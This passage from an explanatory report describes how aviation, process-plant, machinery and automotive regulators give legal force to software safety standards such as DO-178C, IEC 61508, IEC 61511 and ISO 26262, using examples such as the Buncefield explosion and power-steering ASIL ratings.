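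The circular also gives companies credit for past work under DO-178. They may use their DO-178B processes on new projects if those processes have no known deficiencies, have not changed significantly, and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. An old program can be used unchanged in a new aircraft if its service record is acceptable and its original level was high enough. For example, software approved at Level 2 under DO-178A qualifies for Levels B, C and D, but not for Level A. A company that abandoned DO-178 would lose much of this credit.

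Its suppliers would have to change too. Chris Hubbs of Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, said in the webinar that Collins already had trouble finding components developed under DO-178. Many suppliers followed ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, instead, and reconstructing the missing DO-178 evidence was expensive. Hubbs wanted an alternative route but warned that "the first time for anything is risky".

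Makers of new kinds of aircraft have had to seek certification without recognised standards. When the FAA set airworthiness criteria for Joby's air taxi, which takes off vertically and then flies on wings, it had accepted no consensus standards for such aircraft. It would therefore agree on the means of compliance through project-specific papers, according to the Federal Register (2024). Manufacturers' executives later complained at a hearing about the lack of identified standards and transparency, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. When the FAA published guidance listing the requirements it would accept for such aircraft, the manufacturer Beta called it a major victory for the FAA and industry, according to FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance*. These reactions concern whole aircraft rather than software alone, but they suggest that companies may value a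 demanding standard more than the freedom to negotiate.

### Plans, audits and issue papers

Compliance starts with the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The objectives are fixed, but the applicant and the authority negotiate the activities in the plan, such as which checks a tool will perform and which a person will. Once the authority accepts the plan, the applicant must show that it carried out those activities.

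FAA reviewers traditionally audit a project at up to four stages, looking first at the plans, then at early design and code, then at the tests, and finally at the completed evidence. An auditor might choose one requirement for the landing-gear warning and follow its links to the code, the tests and the results. If the links are missing, the auditor has reason to suspect the rest of the work. Early audits matter because a company that learns of a problem only at the end may have to redo years of work.

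The applicant normally has to submit only three of the 22 kinds of record in DO-178C to the certification authority: the plan, an index identifying the exact version of the software, and the final summary. The authority can demand any of the others. The FAA may also choose not to take part in a project's software review, in which case the applicant satisfies the liaison objectives by producing the required documents. EASA's text has no such provision.

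How closely the authorities look depends partly on policy. At a 2016 workshop, the FAA's Peter Skaves said the agency wanted to reduce audits and duplicate approvals by different authorities, and to concentrate on the areas where errors had escaped detection (summarised in Reeve, 2016, *What are Streamlining Processes?*).

When a project raises a question that existing guidance does not answer, FAA staff write an issue paper that records the problem, the applicant's position and the eventual resolution. An FAA order (FAA, 2010) made these papers compulsory for significant technical and regulatory issues, partly to keep the agency's position consistent across projects. EASA uses similar documents called certification review items. One type of review item, the special condition, adds technical requirements where the existing ones are inadequate for a new design.

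Issue papers let an authority deal with new technology years before a committee agrees on guidance. Under DO-178B, for example, the FAA could use them to set terms for object-oriented programming while SC-205 was still arguing about it. But each paper applies to one project, and other companies cannot see it in full. Skaves said the FAA wanted to move the papers' content into circulars, where every applicant could read it.

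### Private engineers who approve work for the FAA

The FAA does not have the staff to examine all the evidence itself, and American law allows it to delegate. It can appoint an individual as a Designated Engineering Representative (DER), with authority to approve technical data on its behalf. Some DERs work for the applicant, and others are consultants the applicant hires. The FAA can also give a manufacturer an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of the company's own staff do this work.

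Critics object that these engineers judge the work of the companies that pay them. An employee who rejects a set of test results may delay the employer's aircraft. A consultant may want to be hired again. Consultants often have other business with applicants too. Reeve, for example, is a DER and the founder of a firm that sells training and auditing to companies seeking approval.

Defenders of delegation reply that a company's engineers know its product much better than a visiting official could, and that the FAA would need far more specialists to replace them. The FAA decides what to delegate, supervises the people it appoints, and can withdraw their authority. DO-178C strengthens this defence because a DER applies objectives that the applicant did not write, and the FAA can use the records to check the decision later. These safeguards help less with judgements made before the objectives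 apply, such as how dangerous a failure would be and therefore which level the software needs.

The argument from expertise also assumes that the applicant understands what its suppliers have built. *Regulatory Compliance in Multi-Tier Supplier Networks* (Goossen and Buster, 2014), a Honeywell study for NASA, casts doubt on this. Industry experts interviewed for the study said that companies accepted suppliers' own assessments of how experienced they were, and let experienced staff go after outsourcing the work, which left too few people who could supervise the suppliers properly.

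Congress has kept delegation but acted on the conflict of interest. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it prohibited supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with employees doing delegated work.

### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from government and industry in several countries to a workshop on a more flexible route to approval. They wanted to reduce the many objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a few general ones. After two more meetings in 2016 they had three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains in detail. For the landing-gear warning, they would work like this:

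- **Intent:** the written description of the warning correctly and completely captures what the people concerned need, including what the hazard assessment and regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the finished program follows that description in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything extra in the program, such as code that silences the warning during maintenance, does no unacceptable harm.

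The Intent property requires developers to show that their requirements are complete, which no DO-178C objective does. The properties demand less in other ways, because they don't prescribe tiers of requirements or a measure of coverage. A company could in principle replace MC/DC with other evidence. Holloway stressed that the new route would supplement DO-178C and be optional.

Reactions to the first public presentation of the Overarching Properties, in September 2016, ranged from anger to eagerness to start. By November 2017 the FAA wanted to recognise the properties as an acceptable means of compliance, according to Patmos Engineering Services' *Overarching Properties*, but several authorities outside the United States had reservations.

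The properties are supposed to be sufficient, meaning that any product with all three deserves approval. Holloway admitted that nobody had conclusively demonstrated this. Supporters had challenged doubters to describe a product that had all three properties but was still unfit for an aircraft, and nobody had done so. Holloway added that DO-178C had never been proved sufficient either, although it had a good record in practice.

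The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence, because the definitions nearly rule one out. A program that does everything it should, and nothing harmful besides, is almost certain to be acceptable. Establishing that a real program fits this description is the difficult part. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, but European case studies revealed deficiencies in them. The group then turned to structured arguments, in which each applicant explains why its evidence is good enough. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) provides a guide to them.

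This gave applicants more freedom but took away much of what made DO-178C convenient. Daw and Holloway point out in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that applicants using the properties must justify both the objectives and the activities that meet them. The applicant cannot know in advance how much evidence will satisfy the authority, which must judge an unfamiliar argument.

Daw and Holloway list more than a dozen case studies, including an autopilot, a control system for an auxiliary power unit and several code generators. They conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. But a decade after the first workshop, the FAA had not issued a circular recognising the properties as a general alternative to DO-178C. The properties now look most useful for technologies that don't yet have agreed objectives.

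### Borrowing another industry's standard

The FAA and EASA have also looked for a way to accept standards from other industries. In June 2019 they set up a joint task force with industry, which drew 20 criteria from DO-178C, its hardware counterpart and the related guidance. A standard that met these criteria might be good enough for aircraft. The task force began assessing ISO 26262 against them but did not finish, and the webinar speakers thought that probably no outside standard would meet them all.

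Collins hoped to use this approach for components from a car-industry supplier, and chose a Level D function, where a failure would have only minor effects. Even at that level, Hubbs worried that evidence acceptable to carmakers might not satisfy the aviation authorities.

General recognition is a long process. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) proposes that industry and the authorities assess the standard together, then study how companies use it in practice. The authorities would next draft guidance to fill the gaps and test it on several certification projects before starting work on a new circular. They also intend to keep control of the 20 criteria rather than hand them to a standards body.

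### What the authorities added

RTCA's committees agreed on 71 objectives for Level A software, but they had no power to stop a manufacturer from ignoring them or adopting an easier document. The FAA and EASA have that power because they can refuse a type certificate. They require alternatives to meet a comparable standard, so a company that pays for Level A work does not have to compete with an airliner manufacturer that skipped it.

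The authorities also made decisions about particular aircraft that no general document could settle, such as whether a plan was adequate, whether the evidence supported the applicant's claims, and what to do about a technology the committee had not considered. The committee saved them from working out the whole method again for every applicant.

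## How IEC 61508 gained legal force in process plants and machinery

IEC 61508 gained legal force indirectly. Legislators wrote broad duties to keep people safe, and regulators then used IEC 61508, or a standard based on it, to judge whether companies had met those duties. For process plants, regulators usually use IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. No general law requires companies to follow IEC 61508, and a chemical plant's shutdown system does not need an equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate.

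### Britain's duty to reduce risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", but does not mention SILs or shutdown systems. Under this test, an employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble needed would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The Act also makes prosecution easier than it is for most crimes. Under Section 40, an accused company must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. According to *Defence of reasonable practicability*, a case summary from Liability Risk and Insurance, prosecutors need only show that conditions at work created a risk of injury. They do not have to identify the precaution the company neglected.

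A company therefore needs evidence that it did enough, and a recognised standard makes that evidence easier to assemble. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells inspectors to expect relevant good practice as a minimum, and lists IEC standards among the documents that may count as good practice. On its functional safety page, HSE calls the British edition of IEC 61508 the general benchmark of good practice, and IEC 61511 the benchmark for process plants.

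Approved Codes of Practice, a type of official guidance, have more legal weight than IEC 61508. If a prosecutor proves that a company ignored a relevant part of a code, the court must find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way. Parliament did not give IEC 61508 this status, but the difference may be small in practice because the company already has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

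Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel in the earlier example builds its shutdown system without following any recognised standard. HSE would want assurance that the risk was no greater than if the owner had followed good practice. The owner would have to work out what reliability IEC 61511 would have required and then show that the system achieved it, which is a large part of the work of complying with the standard. A favourable calculation might not be enough where an accident could harm many people, because HSE then gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable.

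Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must also obey the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which require them to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. The most hazardous sites must submit a safety report. In *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, HSE tells assessors that the report should name the standard used for each safety system and justify any standard that HSE does not currently recognise. If a company cannot show that its design is suitable, HSE recommends using further inspection or enforcement to make it review the system against IEC 61511. A company can show that its maintenance is adequate by documenting its compliance with the IEC 61511 clause on that subject.

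According to the trade magazine Plant & Works Engineering, if a site cannot demonstrate compliance, inspectors visit more often, which costs the company time and money, and they can order improvements, stop an activity or prosecute.

The duty also covers old equipment. Most process plants predate IEC 61508, according to The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2011). When a committee makes a standard stricter, HSE expects owners to check whether their existing plant can meet the new version, and to upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable.

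### What changed after Buncefield

HSE's approach did not ensure that companies used the standard. In 2005, two years after IEC 61511 came out, some fuel depots still relied on simple manual systems to keep tanks from overflowing, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008). The Competent Authority is HSE and an environmental regulator acting jointly.

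On 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. A gauge should have warned staff that the tank was nearly full, and a separate switch should have stopped the flow if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The switch also failed, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

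The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) attributes the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a test lever, which staff needed to padlock in its working position after each test. The supplier had not explained this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could drop and disable the switch. Calculations of failure probability assume that a test leaves the equipment working, but here the test could cause the failure, so more frequent testing would not have helped.

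In March 2007 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for automatic overfill protection that was separate from the gauge and met IEC 61511. It also called for a common method of choosing the SIL. The Board expected the Competent Authority to treat these recommendations as the minimum needed to comply with existing law, and wanted new legislation only if that proved impossible.

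The Board went further than IEC 61511 on one point. The standard allowed overfill protection to depend on a person responding to an alarm, but the Board objected that whatever distracted an operator from the gauge might also make them miss the alarm.

When the Competent Authority reviewed a sample of the SIL assessments that depots had made since the accident, it found fundamental errors that supported this concern. Some companies had been too optimistic about human error or had counted the benefit of human checks twice. For example, a company might assume that its operator would miss the gauge one time in ten and the alarm one time in ten, and conclude that the operator would miss both only one time in a hundred. If the same distraction caused both mistakes, the true figure would be nearer one in ten, and the automatic system would need to be ten times as reliable as the company thought.

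The Competent Authority therefore proposed a minimum of SIL 1, even where a company's own assessment might suggest a lower level. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together regulators, trade associations and unions under a senior industry figure, adopted this minimum in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Owners of large petrol tanks had six months to compare their sites with the new guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the Competent Authority. SIL 1 was a modest minimum because it allows up to one failure in ten demands, but an owner's risk assessment could require a higher level.

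The guidance was not law, and owners could propose alternatives where automatic shutdown would create more serious risks elsewhere, such as a dangerous pressure surge in a pipeline when the flow stops suddenly. But they had to show that the alternative reduced risk equally well. Even then, it was supposed to include an overfill system of at least SIL 1, so British owners of these tanks had almost no way to avoid the standard altogether.

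The Competent Authority's 2008 draft allowed existing sites time to upgrade, with a target of the end of 2011 and exceptions for practical difficulties. Process Engineering's *Safety of tank storage facilities* later reported that many sites had installed automatic protection, but that progress was hard to track because each site agreed its own timetable.

Court proceedings against five companies over the accident ended in 2010. The fines listed by the Competent Authority come to about £4.35 million and the costs to another £4.08 million, although HSE's *Buncefield response* gives a combined total of almost £10 million. The charges concerned general safety duties, major-accident prevention and water pollution, and none was for breaching IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. The oil company Total, which managed the site, and the joint venture that operated it received most of the fines. The companies that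 designed and installed the switch had to pay £1,000 each.

### OSHA's rule on good engineering practice

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates processes involving large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals under its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but the rule does not specify which standards qualify for safety systems.

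In November 1999 ISA, the instrument engineers' society, asked OSHA about its standard S84.01. OSHA accepted S84.01 as good engineering practice in a letter of 23 March 2000. An employer would be in compliance if it documented its choice of the standard and met all its requirements and the related parts of the rule. OSHA declined to make S84.01 the only acceptable practice, and noted that it did not determine when a plant needed a safety system, which employers had to decide for themselves.

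OSHA accepted the next edition, ANSI/ISA-84.00.01-2004, in a letter that Primatech's *The need to comply with IEC 61511 / ISA 84* (2012) dates to 29 November 2005. This edition was IEC 61511 with modifications, so the letter brought the methods of IEC 61508 into American enforcement, although OSHA had not endorsed IEC 61508 itself. Companies that ran hazardous plants had helped write the standard that OSHA could now use against them. The chair of the committee behind the 2004 edition came from the chemical company DuPont, and the members listed by ISA (2004) included employees of ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Britain's safety regulator, HSE.

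OSHA had already used the earlier edition in this way. In April 2004 an explosion at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois killed five workers. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* reports that OSHA cited the company that October for, among other violations, failing to document that controllers installed before 1997 complied with good practices "such as" ISA 84.01. Because of the words "such as", the company could argue that it had followed another suitable practice.

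OSHA's enforcement memorandum *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) explains that employers may choose which practices to follow, or write their own, provided these also represent recognised good practice. But if an employer adopts a standard and then departs from an applicable "shall" provision, OSHA presumes a violation, though the employer can still try to justify the departure. OSHA makes no such presumption where the standard uses "should". A committee's choice between the two words can therefore change the legal position of American companies that adopt its standard.

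When OSHA issued an earlier version of the memorandum in June 2015, some in industry complained that it had changed the rule without following the formal procedure, according to Kenexis' *5 things you should know about OSHA's latest PSM interpretation*. OSHA replaced that version in 2016 but maintained that its policy had not changed in substance.

Owners of old plants face looser rules in the United States than in Britain. OSHA does not require employers to upgrade existing equipment to meet a new edition of a standard unless that edition explicitly applies to such equipment. They must instead document that the equipment is designed, maintained, tested and operating safely.

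Many hazardous processes fall outside the rule. In its 2000 letter, OSHA warned that employers running these processes could still violate the "general duty clause" if their safety systems did not conform to S84.01 and could expose workers to serious harm. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

### Harmonised standards for machinery in the EU

EU machinery law applies mainly to manufacturers, who must ensure that a machine meets essential safety requirements before they sell it. Suppose a metal press has a light beam that stops it when a hand enters the danger area. The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires that a fault in the control system's hardware or software not lead to a hazardous situation, but it does not explain how to design the electronics.

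Manufacturers can follow a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Doing so creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Two such standards deal with safety-related control systems. EN 62061 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to machinery, while EN ISO 13849-1 has its own grades, called performance levels.

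IEC 61508 exists as a European standard, EN 61508, but the Commission has not cited it under machinery law because it is too general. A harmonised standard has to connect a product with particular legal requirements, whereas IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry and leaves decisions about tolerable risk to others. A press manufacturer that used only IEC 61508 would still have to explain how its control system satisfied the Directive, even if the system was excellent. The standard influences machinery mostly through EN 62061, which relies on it for the design of complex electronic components.

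The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. It keeps the presumption of conformity but limits self-assessment further. Under the Directive, manufacturers of certain high-risk machines could assess their own products if they followed harmonised standards that covered all the relevant requirements. The Regulation still allows this for many such machines, including some presses. For a shorter list of products, manufacturers must use an independent assessment body even if they have followed every relevant standard. This list includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

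The Regulation also treats software sold separately as a safety component if it performs a safety function. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks where the risk warrants it, which IEC 61508's drafters largely left to other documents. If the standards bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, the Commission may under certain conditions write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity, so committees have less power to delay the rules by failing to agree.

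### Contracts, certificates and insurance

Plant owners bear most of the legal risk but rarely design their own sensors and controllers. They can pass the requirements on to suppliers through purchasing contracts. If the vessel's owner orders a sensor suitable for SIL 2, the supplier has to deliver one or break the contract, even in a country whose regulators have never mentioned IEC 61508. The owner can also waive the requirement, which the supplier could not expect a regulator to do.

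When a product has a certificate, each customer does not have to examine its design. Once big customers ask for certificates, a manufacturer without one may lose sales, even if the law does not require it. By 2007, according to the Buncefield Board, a number of level sensors had certificates for SIL 2 or SIL 3 applications.

Insurers provide a further incentive. Lewis writes in *David Lewis discusses the value of adopting a new international standard* that an accredited certificate can reassure insurers, reduce premiums and make a safety case more convincing to HSE. He was recommending the standard and gives no figures for the savings, so this is weak evidence that insurance changed what companies did.

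Purchasing works only if customers know what to ask for. At Buncefield, the Competent Authority criticized the installer for not properly specifying what it needed and the supplier for not asking what the switch was for. The depot's operator had taken its contractors' work for granted. Even if the switch had been well designed and certified, nobody would have learned from the certificate alone that they had to fit the padlock.

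### How strongly each route binds

| Route | What the company must do | What happens if it does not follow the standard |
|---|---|---|
| British safety law | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | It must show that its own method is at least as safe |
| OSHA's process safety rule | Follow recognised good engineering practice | It may choose another recognised practice, but must then follow that one |
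| EU machinery law | Meet the essential safety requirements | It loses the presumption of conformity, and for some machines needs an outside assessment |
| Purchasing contract | Deliver what the contract specifies | It breaks the contract, unless the customer agrees to a change |
| Insurance | Satisfy the insurer | It may pay more for cover |

A contract that names the standard leaves the least room for another method but binds only the companies that sign it. Among the laws, Britain's puts the most pressure on a company that departs from the standard, because the burden of proof is on the company and old plants are not exempt. OSHA gives employers more choice at the start but holds them closely to whatever they choose. EU machinery law gives the most freedom in choosing a method, though a manufacturer that cannot show conformity is not allowed to sell the machine.

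The British and American rules for existing plants also depend on inspectors finding problems. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the authority before an airliner enters service, but Buncefield's operator ran the depot for over a year with a switch that its staff did not know how to keep in working order.

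## How carmakers and other industries changed IEC 61508 for their own use

Chemical plants mostly follow IEC 61511 rather than IEC 61508 itself, and makers of presses follow IEC 62061 or ISO 13849. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the committees for particular industries kept some of IEC 61508's concepts unchanged and reworked others to suit local practice. Such changes can fit the rules to an industry, weaken them, or do both.

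Carmakers wanted their own version of IEC 61508 because the standard suits a plant that engineers build once, fit with a safety system and test on site. A carmaker assembles a million copies of a product from many suppliers' parts and sells them to drivers it does not train. The chipmaker Renesas says that car companies had difficulty following IEC 61508 fully and justifying their departures from it. Space, weight and cost also mattered more in a car than the standard allowed for.

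### From a German working group to ISO 26262

The German car industry began paying attention to IEC 61508 in 2001, when it became a German standard. According to *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (Ross, 2016), letters between the carmakers' association, VDA, and the association of TÜV companies led to a working group of manufacturers and suppliers. In 2004, the year Ross joined, the group designed the first structures for a car standard. It then worked out many of the details with French colleagues. An ISO working group first met in Berlin in autumn 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and people still called the draft the "FAKRA standard" after the German committee.

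The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) had published guidelines about ten years before the ISO work began. It traces the ISO standard's treatment of "controllability", a driver's ability to avoid harm, partly to those guidelines and partly to European research projects.

ISO published ISO 26262 in November 2011, for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The 2018 revision extended it to all road vehicles except mopeds, as arc42's *ISO 26262* notes. (A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in cars.)

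### How a hazard gets its ASIL

ISO 26262 replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- **Severity**, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries)
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, for how often the car is in that situation
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, where C3 means that an average driver would struggle to avoid the harm

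The standard combines the ratings with a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding them. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero for any rating, means "quality management" (QM), for which the company's ordinary quality controls are enough. Addition works because each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten, so adding steps multiplies probabilities.

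Suppose a car has electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort. If the motor cuts out, the driver can still steer through the mechanical link, but the wheel suddenly becomes heavy. In a fast bend the car might run wide into oncoming traffic. Engineers might rate this failure and some related ones as follows:

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
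|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance lost while parking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Assistance lost in a fast bend, light car | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Assistance lost in a fast bend, heavy car | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Motor turns the wheels by itself at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The worst situation determines the rating, so the parking result does not help the carmaker. Ratings can also change as cars change. *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System* (2020) found that the ASIL for power steering had shifted, because newer cars put higher forces on the steering and a sudden loss of assistance could be catastrophic. In a steer-by-wire car with no mechanical backup, an electrical failure could leave the driver with no steering. Becker, Brewer and colleagues treat this hazard separately from lost assistance in *Functional Safety Considerations for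 Foundational Steering Systems*.

IEC 61508 lets the plant owner decide what accident frequency is tolerable. ISO 26262 builds that decision into its table, so two carmakers who agree on the ratings will get the same ASIL, and disagreements shift to the ratings themselves. This suits an industry that sells similar products everywhere.

### How a fatal hazard can end up without an ASIL

The VDA publishes tables of exposure ratings for common driving situations, but controllability is harder to establish. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) pointed out that engineers assign ASILs before they know how the car will warn the driver. Proper tests with drivers would be slow and expensive, and would need design details that do not yet exist.

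The study gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the radar's limitations may prevent the system from slowing the car safely, and it may hit the one in front. The standard's own examples suggest S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and at most C1 for controllability. These add up to no more than 6, so a potentially fatal hazard is rated QM. Van Eikema Hommes acknowledged that other driving situations might raise the final rating, but found it unclear what evidence showed that drivers would cope so easily. Experience with cockpit automation suggested that sharing control with a computer could be dangerous.

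DO-178C avoids this problem by considering only severity. Van Eikema Hommes called this the most conservative approach and suggested using it wherever valid statistics were missing. It would put many more car functions at the top level. Some people in the industry objected to the cost, while others thought large production runs would absorb it.

Low exposure causes a related problem for systems that act only in emergencies. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) found that some severe scenarios were rated QM or ASIL A because they were so rare, even though the system was meant for rare events. IEC 61508 also sets lower requirements when demands are rare, but it requires an explicit estimate of how often they will occur. For automated cars, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording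 the fault tests and observer studies behind each controllability rating so that a reviewer can check them.

### Software, hardware and the missing fifth level

Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 has tables that recommend software techniques more strongly at higher levels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, for error handling, an ASIL C design should be able to continue with reduced functions after a fault, while an ASIL D design should also have independent parallel channels. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC, the aviation industry's strictest coverage measure, for the most critical car software (ASIL D).

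For random hardware failures, the usual target at ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. At ASIL B and C it is one per 10 million hours, and ASIL A has no numerical target. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows up to four such failures a year for each safety goal. Engineers must also limit the share of hardware faults that could cause the hazard by themselves without being caught, to no more than 1% at ASIL D.

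The ASIL D target is at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and ISO 26262 has no higher level. Its severity scale also stops at S3, whether one person would die or fifty. An obvious justification for having no higher level is that a car crash usually kills a few people, while a failure at a chemical plant can kill hundreds. The limit on severity mattered less when the standard covered only passenger cars, but since 2018 it has also covered buses.

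### Splitting a requirement between two parts

A carmaker can reduce the work for ASIL D by splitting a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, either of which can prevent the hazard. For example, to stop the power steering from turning the wheels by itself, one program could control the motor while another, on a separate chip, monitors it and cuts the power if it malfunctions.

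If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the parts must add up to the original level. The carmaker could develop both programs to ASIL B, or one to C and the other to A. It could also leave the control program at QM and develop the monitor to ASIL D, which can save a lot of work when the control program is large and the monitor is small.

Splitting suits a product built by many suppliers because it lets a carmaker concentrate the strictest work in a simple part. But the two parts may not be independent. For example, two programs written from the same mistaken specification can both accept a wrong steering command. A monitor that does a different and simpler job is a better defence than a second version of the same program, but someone must still specify correctly what counts as misbehaviour.

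### Reviews that the manufacturer organises

ISO 26262 requires three kinds of check. Confirmation reviews examine important documents such as the hazard analysis, an audit examines how the company carried out the process, and an assessment judges whether the finished system is safe. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the checkers must be. At ASIL D the assessor must come from outside the department that did the work, but may work for the same company. IEC 61508 requires the assessor at SIL 4 to come from an independent organisation.

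Ekkehard Helmig, a lawyer who advises car industry suppliers, examined these arrangements in an article for the conference organiser IQPC. An employee who rejects a result may upset a supervisor, miss a deadline or exceed a budget. Helmig cited Grabs and Metz, who complained at a 2012 conference that the standard's idea of independence did not prevent economic bias or "selective hiring". He also described a known defect that made an engine fail at high speed, so that the driver had to cross between lorries from the fast lane to the hard shoulder. The defect had reportedly received only ASIL A. Outsiders cannot check the story because Helmig did not name the manufacturer, but a company that rates its own hazards has an incentive to rate them low.

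### The airbag ruling and the state of the art

Carmakers adopted ISO 26262 quickly even though, as Automotive IQ's *Car safety* points out, no government demanded it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which mostly set performance tests and do not require a particular development process. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before it goes on sale, largely under United Nations regulations for particular systems. The steering regulation, No. 79, requires manufacturers to explain the safety concept behind complex electronics and show what happens when they fail, but it does not require ISO 26262. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to requiring it by stating that assessors of such systems should be competent in the standard.

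Much of the legal pressure comes from product liability instead. In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a crash. The driver said they went off when the car hit a pothole or swerved onto an unpaved verge, and that they injured a neck artery and led to a stroke. BMW had recalled earlier models in 1999 to change their airbag software, and this car had a newer version. An expert told the court that ultrasonic sensors around the car could have confirmed contact with an object before the airbags fired. The appeal court rejected the claim because such sensors were expensive and not "state of the art".

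Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that decision on 16 June 2009. According to the BGH's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a manufacturer must take every reasonable precaution that the latest science and technology make possible when the product goes on sale. Industry custom does not determine what is possible, because a whole industry may lag behind. A manufacturer need not use ideas that are still at the design stage. Courts must consider cost, but they should expect more where lives are at risk. The BGH sent the case back for the lower court to re-examine the facts, without finding BMW liable.

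The ruling came two years before ISO 26262 and does not mention it, but its reasoning makes the standard hard for a carmaker to ignore. Once experts from the whole industry have written down what is practicable, a company that did less will struggle to argue that it could not have done more. Compliance is not a complete defence, because a court could still find that a better design was ready for production. Helmig reports that carmakers wrote ISO 26262 into supply contracts before it took effect, which passed its requirements on to suppliers.

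### Plants, machines, railways and medical devices

IEC 61511 is for companies that design and run process plants, while manufacturers of new devices for those plants still use IEC 61508. Its best-known concession is credit for prior use. An owner can choose a device because it has worked well in similar conditions, without the full development evidence that IEC 61508 requires. If a plant has run 200 valves of one type for ten years, testing them yearly, and none has failed dangerously, the 3/n rule lets the owner be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 3 in 17.5 million hours. With yearly tests, this means an average failure probability of at most 0.00075 per valve, well below the 0.002 allowed for the whole safety function in the pressure vessel example.

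For a valve in dirty or corrosive fluid, past performance in service may be better evidence than a certificate based on laboratory data. But this evidence depends on the quality of the owner's records, and it is weaker for devices containing software, so IEC 61511 requires more evidence for them.

Hänninen and colleagues describe how IEC 62061, one of the two machinery standards, sets SILs from the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people could avoid it. The other, ISO 13849-1, uses performance levels from a to e and helps small machine builders by offering standard circuit structures to choose from. Neither standard goes beyond the equivalent of SIL 3. That limit is easier to defend for machines than for buses, because a machine usually endangers only the few people near it.

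The railway standards kept all four SILs. At the higher levels, different people must write, test and verify the software, and the person who validates it must have a separate reporting line. The medical software standard, IEC 62304, takes less from IEC 61508. It has three classes, based on whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or serious injury or death. Developers must assume the software will fail, so they cannot lower the class by arguing that a fault is unlikely, but they can do so by adding protection outside the software.

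| Standard | Levels | Software demands | Who must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1–4 | Techniques graded by SIL | An independent person at SIL 1, rising to an independent organisation at SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | ASIL A–D, with QM below | Techniques graded by ASIL, including MC/DC at D | At ASIL D, someone outside the responsible department, who may be an employee |
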